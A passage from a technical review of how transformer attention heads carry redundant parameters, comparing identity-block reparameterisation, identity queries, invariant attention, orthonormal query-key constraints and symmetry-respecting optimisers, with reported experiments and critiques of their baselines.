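which favours directions the head already uses. Weight decay changes too. On balanced factors, it penalises twice the sum of the QK matrix's singular values. On the product, it penalises the sum of their squares. For singular values of 8 and 2, the two penalties are 20 and 68. The smaller singular value accounts for 20% of the first penalty but only 6% of the second, so weight decay on the factors pushes harder towards low rank.

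### Fixing a block to the identity

A better option is to keep the factors and remove their surplus entries. van Nierop suggested in 2024 that one could replace some of a transformer's parameters with the identity, but gave no explicit form and no experiments. Zhao (2025), in *Accelerating Attention with Basis Decomposition*, works one out. Split the key weights into their first 64 columns and the rest, $W_K = (K_1 \;\; K_2)$, and set

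$$W_K' = K_1^{-1} W_K = (I \;\; K_1^{-1} K_2), \qquad W_Q' = K_1^\top W_Q .$$

The QK matrix stays the same, because $K_1$ cancels. Any further change of basis would change the identity block, so this removes all 4,096 dimensions of redundancy, as well as the sign flips that singular vectors allow. The same method works for values and outputs, with $W_V' = V_1^{-1} W_V$ and $W_O' = W_O V_1$, where $V_1$ contains the first 64 columns of $W_V$.

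This fails only if $K_1$ or $V_1$ has no inverse. Zhao proves that a random matrix with continuously distributed entries is invertible with probability 1, and argues that the noise in stochastic gradient descent makes trained weights behave like such a matrix. In practice, blocks that are almost singular cause the problems. For example, a head with a one-dimensional head space that reads a two-dimensional residual stream might have key weights $(0.001, 1)$ and query weights $(2, 1)$. Fixing the first key weight to 1 gives key weights $(1, 1000)$ and query weights $(0.002, 0.001)$. If the original first key weight changed from 0.001 to −0.001, the head would compute almost the same scores, but the second key weight after fixing would change from 1000 to −1000.

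For a finished model, this is only a rounding problem. Zhao tries both the first and the last block of columns and keeps the one that reproduces the product more accurately. The problem is more serious for a model trained in this form from the start. In the example, removing the flat directions removes a path to a good minimum, because an ordinary head can move the key weight through zero in a few small steps, while the reduced head has to take a long route. This contradicts van Nierop's argument that removing flat directions doesn't remove any such path.

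Converting DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a language model with 16 billion parameters, took four seconds and required no retraining. It made the key and value projections 34% faster and their weights 25% smaller. Perplexity rose by 0.02% in 16-bit arithmetic and by 0.0004% in 32-bit arithmetic, as we would expect if rounding is the only source of error. The saving in weights is proportional to $d_h/d$, so it would be only one twelfth of the key and value weights in GPT-2. If RoPE rotates all of a head's coordinates, too little freedom is left to fix a block on the query-key side, so the method works only for values and outputs.

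Zhao also trained translation models in the reduced form without retuning hyperparameters. Their BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches human references, were comparable to those of ordinary attention. If the redundancy were a serious obstacle to training, we might have expected removing it to improve the scores. The comparison isn't conclusive, because badly conditioned blocks could have cancelled out a benefit.

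### Identity query weights

Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, remove far more by stacking the query weights of all heads in a layer into one $d$ by $d$ matrix and replacing it with the identity. In GPT-2, the first head's query would then be the first 64 coordinates of the normalised residual stream, the second head's query the next 64, and so on. Attention in each layer has four matrices of this size, so this removes 25% of its parameters.

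The freedom inside the heads is too small to justify this. On the query-key side it has $12 \times 4{,}096 = 49{,}152$ dimensions per layer, while the stacked query matrix $W_Q$ has 589,824 entries. Karbevski and Mijoski get the remaining freedom by changing the basis of the residual stream. If $W_Q$ is invertible, we can represent the token by $W_Q x$ instead of $x$, and replace $W_K$ by $W_K W_Q^{-1}$ and $W_V$ by $W_V W_Q^{-1}$. Every query, key and value stays the same, and the new query matrix is the identity. This also works with RoPE, because the basis inside each head doesn't change.

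However, the skip connections force all layers to share one basis for the residual stream, and a basis that suits one layer's queries generally won't suit another's, so the proofs need strong assumptions. In a model without normalisation but with the usual skip connections, Karbevski and Mijoski can remove the query matrix of a single layer. To remove every layer's query matrix, they have to drop the skip connections around the MLPs or make all layers share the same weights. GPT-2 satisfies neither condition, and it uses normalisation.

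GPT-2 is far from the case the theory describes. Its 12 query matrices have 7.08 million entries, but its known symmetries have only about 1.47 million dimensions in total, including those on the value-output side. So the reduced model almost certainly can't compute everything the original can. For instance, two heads in the same layer can no longer build their queries from the same coordinates. If the reduced model performs equally well, the query weights are unnecessary in practice, but that doesn't make them redundant in the exact sense.

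Karbevski and Mijoski tested this by training GPT-2-style models on about 29.5 billion tokens of web text:

| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.95M | 2.944 |
| Ordinary, smaller MLP | 77.88M | 2.955 |
| Ordinary, narrower residual stream | 79.73M | 2.956 |
| Identity queries | 77.88M | 2.944 |
| Identity queries, larger MLP | 84.95M | 2.929 |

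Removing the query weights did not raise the loss, while shrinking an ordinary model in other ways raised it slightly. Using the saved parameters to enlarge the MLP gave the best result.

The choice of learning rates favours the new design. Karbevski and Mijoski searched for the peak learning rates of the models with identity queries and used 0.0016 and 0.0022, but they used the standard 0.0006 for the ordinary models and didn't report a similar search. They explain that larger steps are safe because scores now depend on one learned matrix instead of a product of two, which is plausible. However, the differences in the table are at most 0.027 and come from single runs, so better tuning of the baseline could change the ranking.

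The identity also removes only part of the redundancy. We can no longer change one head's query-key basis on its own, but the value-output side still has all 4,096 dimensions of redundancy per head.

### Working with invariants

François and Ravera object to symmetry breaking because the preferred directions it introduces may obscure relational structure, which is what a model has learned about how tokens relate to each other. A fixed bias can't hide this structure, since we can still compute the head's QK matrix. But the bias could change what the head learns, and nobody has compared the QK matrices of models with and without it.

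Their alternative is to build attention from invariants. In its purest form, the score between two tokens depends only on their lengths and their dot product:

$$s_{ij} = f\left(x_i^\top x_j,\; \|x_i\|^2,\; \|x_j\|^2\right),$$

where $f$ is a small learned function. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the token vectors themselves, so this kind of attention needs no query, key, value or output weights.

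Such a head would be very limited. Suppose each token's vector is one of several perpendicular features of length 1. All pairs of different features then have the same lengths and a dot product of 0, so they all get the same score. The head couldn't learn to attend from one particular feature to another, which even the toy models of Franco and colleagues did. A learned matrix between the two vectors would restore this ability, but the score would then depend on the basis of the residual stream. François and Ravera present the design as an idealised prototype, not a replacement for ordinary attention, and they report no experiments with any of their proposals.

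They also suggest keeping the ordinary weights and removing the part of the gradient that points along the orbit:

$$\dot\theta = -P_\perp(\theta)\, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $P_\perp$ projects onto the directions perpendicular to the orbit. But the gradient has no component along the orbit. If we use the same metric (the same way of measuring lengths and angles) for the gradient and the projection, the projection does nothing and we are left with ordinary gradient flow.

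The choice of metric does matter, as François and Ravera acknowledge. In the one-dimensional head with query weight $a$, key weight $b$ and loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 6)^2$, ordinary gradient flow changes the product $ab$ at the rate $-(a^2 + b^2)\,e$, where $e = ab - 6$ is the error. This rate is about $-13e$ near $(2, 3)$ and $-37e$ near $(6, 1)$. If we measure changes as percentages, with the squared length $(\delta_a/a)^2 + (\delta_b/b)^2$, the rate becomes $-2(ab)^2 e$. This is about $-72e$ near both points, so the head learns at the same speed wherever it is on its orbit. The change of metric has this effect with or without a projection.

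Projection doesn't make the weights unique either. Wang and Wang show that the space of functions is curved in a way that makes the final weights depend on the path taken during training. Two runs could start from the same weights, never move directly along the orbit, and reach the same function by different routes, but end up in different bases.

### Orthonormal queries and keys

Guerrero requires the rows of each head's weight matrix $W_Q$ to be orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so $W_Q W_Q^\top = I$. The same holds for $W_K$. If we replace $W_Q$ by $S W_Q$, the new rows are orthonormal only if $S S^\top = I$. The constraint therefore rules out stretches and shears but allows every joint rotation of queries and keys, so all of the rotational redundancy remains.

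The constraint also rules out functions. For a QK matrix $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, we now have

$$M M^\top = W_Q^\top W_K W_K^\top W_Q = W_Q^\top W_Q ,$$

which is a projection onto a 64-dimensional subspace in a head of GPT-2's size. All 64 nonzero singular values of $M$ therefore equal 1. Such a head can't respond more strongly to one pair of directions than to another, except through the LayerNorm gains that rescale its input. In total, the constraint removes 4,160 of the head's dimensions. Half of these were redundant stretches and shears, and the other half described different functions.

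To train under the constraint, Guerrero modifies Adam as follows:

1. Project the gradient onto the directions that keep the rows orthonormal to first order.
2. Average the projected gradients and divide by a running measure of their size, using one number per head instead of one per weight.
3. Limit the step to a tenth of the length of the head's weights.
4. Restore exact orthonormality by setting all singular values of the updated matrix to 1.

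The main test was CIFAR-10 image classification with a four-layer transformer that receives each image as 16 patches. Each row of the table averages 12 runs from different random starts, each using 10,000 training images. The rows differ only in how the query and key weights are treated.

| Query and key weights | Test accuracy | Gain over AdamW, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, AdamW | 36.11% | – |
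| Orthonormal, never updated | 37.81% | 1.69 |
| Orthonormal, fixed-step gradient descent | 38.09% | 1.97 |
| Orthonormal, modified Adam | 42.90% | 6.79 |

The modified Adam beat AdamW from all 12 starts. With 50,000 images and longer training, its lead grew to 10.88 points.

In Guerrero's ablation, the improvement came from the step rule. Replacing the fixed step with the adaptive, capped one raised accuracy by 4.63 points. Neither changing the projection nor respecting rotations made a significant difference. A version that kept a separate average for each weight, and so depended on the basis, reached 43.09% accuracy. Adding a large constant to the divisor made the steps shrink along with the gradient, and accuracy fell by 2.60 points.

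AdamW also rescales gradients, so the step rule alone doesn't explain why the new method beats it. The comparison lacks an unconstrained head that takes equally large capped steps, which would help separate the effect of the constraint from that of the steps. The baseline may also be weak, since fixed random query and key weights did better than weights trained with AdamW. With 50,000 images, the AdamW model fitted its training data almost perfectly, so the constraint may mainly reduce overfitting.

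The results didn't carry over to modular addition. Networks trained on this task often memorise their training examples first and generalise much later, a delay known as grokking. With settings meant to stabilise training, the model trained with AdamW generalised in all five runs, while the constrained model did so in only two.

The method is also slower than AdamW. Guerrero reports 1.82 seconds per epoch against 0.73, about 2.5 times as long, but the timings in the ablation are 2.87 and 0.73 seconds, almost four times as long.

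### Optimisers that respect the symmetry

Shirodkar leaves the architecture alone and changes only the updates. The method covers several symmetries, including rotations inside heads, the rescaling of MLP weights and normalisation gains, and a shift of all output logits. For an Adam-style optimiser, each step works as follows:

1. Split the gradient into a part along the orbit and the rest.
2. Rescale the part along the orbit with one number per orbit dimension, or drop it.
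3. Rescale the rest coordinate by coordinate, as in Adam. For rotations, do this along axes that turn with the head, namely the eigenvectors of $W_Q W_Q^\top + W_K W_K^\top$.
4. Project the result again, because the rescaling can reintroduce motion along the orbit.

The projection for rotations uses the angular momentum from the section on training speed. Let $U_Q$ and $U_K$ be the proposed updates to a head's query and key weights, and let $M = W_Q W_Q^\top + W_K W_K^\top$ and $T = U_Q W_Q^\top + U_K W_K^\top$. The joint rotation in the update is $(A W_Q, A W_K)$, where $A$ is the antisymmetric matrix that solves

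$$A M + M A = T - T^\top .$$

The right-hand side is the update's angular momentum. Subtracting the rotation makes it zero, so this projection directly removes the kind of motion that Silverstein and colleagues blame for ECD's poor results. Nobody seems to have tried the projection with ECD.

We can apply the projection to the query $(3, 1)$ and the key $(2, -1)$. A Muon-style step that raises the score moves the query in the direction $(0.894, -0.447)$ and the key in the direction $(0.949, 0.316)$. After we remove the joint rotation, these become $(0.851, -0.316)$ and $(0.992, 0.404)$. To first order, the score rises by 5.40 times the step size in both cases. Removing the rotation never changes the first-order effect of a step, because motion along the orbit doesn't change the function. Any benefit from the projection must come from larger steps, or from how the position on the orbit affects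 later updates.

Shirodkar nevertheless reports large benefits. The table shows which symmetries each experiment covers.

| Experiment | Symmetries treated | New optimiser | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer language model: gap between validation and training loss | all | 0.67 | 5.88 (AdamW) |
| Vision transformer: validation loss | rescalings | 1.71 | 2.12 (AdamW) |
| 24-layer arithmetic model: runs that generalised | head rotations | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 (Muon) |
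| 8-layer modular addition: final accuracy | head rotations | 97.7% | 86.7% (Muon) |

The first experiment deliberately overtrained a model on 10 million tokens until it memorised them. Validation loss rose sharply with AdamW but stayed close to training loss with the new optimiser. We can't tell how much the attention rotations contributed, because the optimiser handled all the symmetries at once. Plain Muon also limited the gap between training and validation loss, with a validation loss of 4.88 compared with 4.78 for the symmetry-respecting version. An optimiser can therefore avoid most of AdamW's overfitting on this task without removing orbit motion. The vision experiment treated only rescalings, and validation loss improved but accuracy did not.

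The two arithmetic experiments do isolate head rotations from the other symmetries. Chance can't explain the difference between ten of eleven runs and none. Equivariance under rotations can't explain it either, because plain Muon already has that property. The new version also removes orbit motion, orthogonalises updates differently, and changes how strongly weight decay acts.

Weight decay is a concern because it strongly affects grokking. On a one-layer model, Shirodkar found that the new optimiser effectively applied more weight decay than plain Muon at the same setting. The new optimiser needed 4,160 steps to generalise and plain Muon needed 5,080, but plain Muon needed only 4,120 when given the same effective weight decay. Shirodkar concludes that the speed-up comes from weight decay but argues that the gain in reliability doesn't, because even with the full weight decay plain Muon generalised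 in at most one run out of three, while the new optimiser generalised in all three. The baseline in the 24-layer experiment was plain Muon without this correction, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain with it.

The 8-layer experiment gives another reason for caution, because about four fifths of the gain over plain Muon doesn't depend on identifying the redundancy correctly. These models use RoPE, which leaves only one free angle per plane on the query-key side. An optimiser that removed just those rotations reached 97.7%, while one that removed all joint rotations, including many that do change the function, still reached 95.5%. The 2.2-point difference fits the theory, but it comes from three runs per optimiser.

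In a separate set of 8-layer runs, the rotation method had a validation loss of 2.638 bits per byte, compared with 3.278 for plain Muon. A control that suppressed nearly flat directions without treating the symmetry did no better than plain Muon. These results are some evidence for an effect specific to the rotation method, although the question of weight decay remains open.

The method is fast enough to test further. The Muon version takes about 10 to 15% longer than plain Muon, and handling rotations adds 2.6 to 3.8% per step.

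### What an interpreter gains

Fixing a block to the identity gives every function one set of weights, but it doesn't make the axes meaningful. The 12th coordinate of each key becomes the 12th coordinate of the residual stream plus a mixture of coordinates 65 to 768. If we had fixed the last block instead of the first, it would be a different combination of residual stream coordinates. The choice of block has nothing to do with the model's features. The canonical form from singular values at least depends on what the head does, and we can compute it after normal training.

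With identity queries, each query coordinate is a coordinate of the residual stream. This is useful if the residual stream has meaningful axes of its own, but the preferred axes that Adam creates there often seem to be by-products of training. Karbevski and Mijoski measured only loss, so it's unknown whether heads in their models are easier to interpret.

Guerrero's constraint makes all the nonzero singular values equal, so the singular value decomposition can't single out any direction within the head. We would have to find axes from data instead.

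If an optimiser respects rotations exactly, rotating a head's initial weights rotates the final head in the same way. If those initial weights also come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as independent normal numbers with equal variance, every rotated version of a trained head is as likely as the original. Head space then has no accidental axes, and a head's individual coordinates carry no information about what it has learned.

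One of Shirodkar's findings seems to conflict with this. In a one-layer model, the nearly flat directions lined up with the coordinate axes more closely under the new optimiser (0.889) than under plain Muon with matched weight decay (0.718). If those are axes of head space, something other than the equivariant updates must have favoured them.
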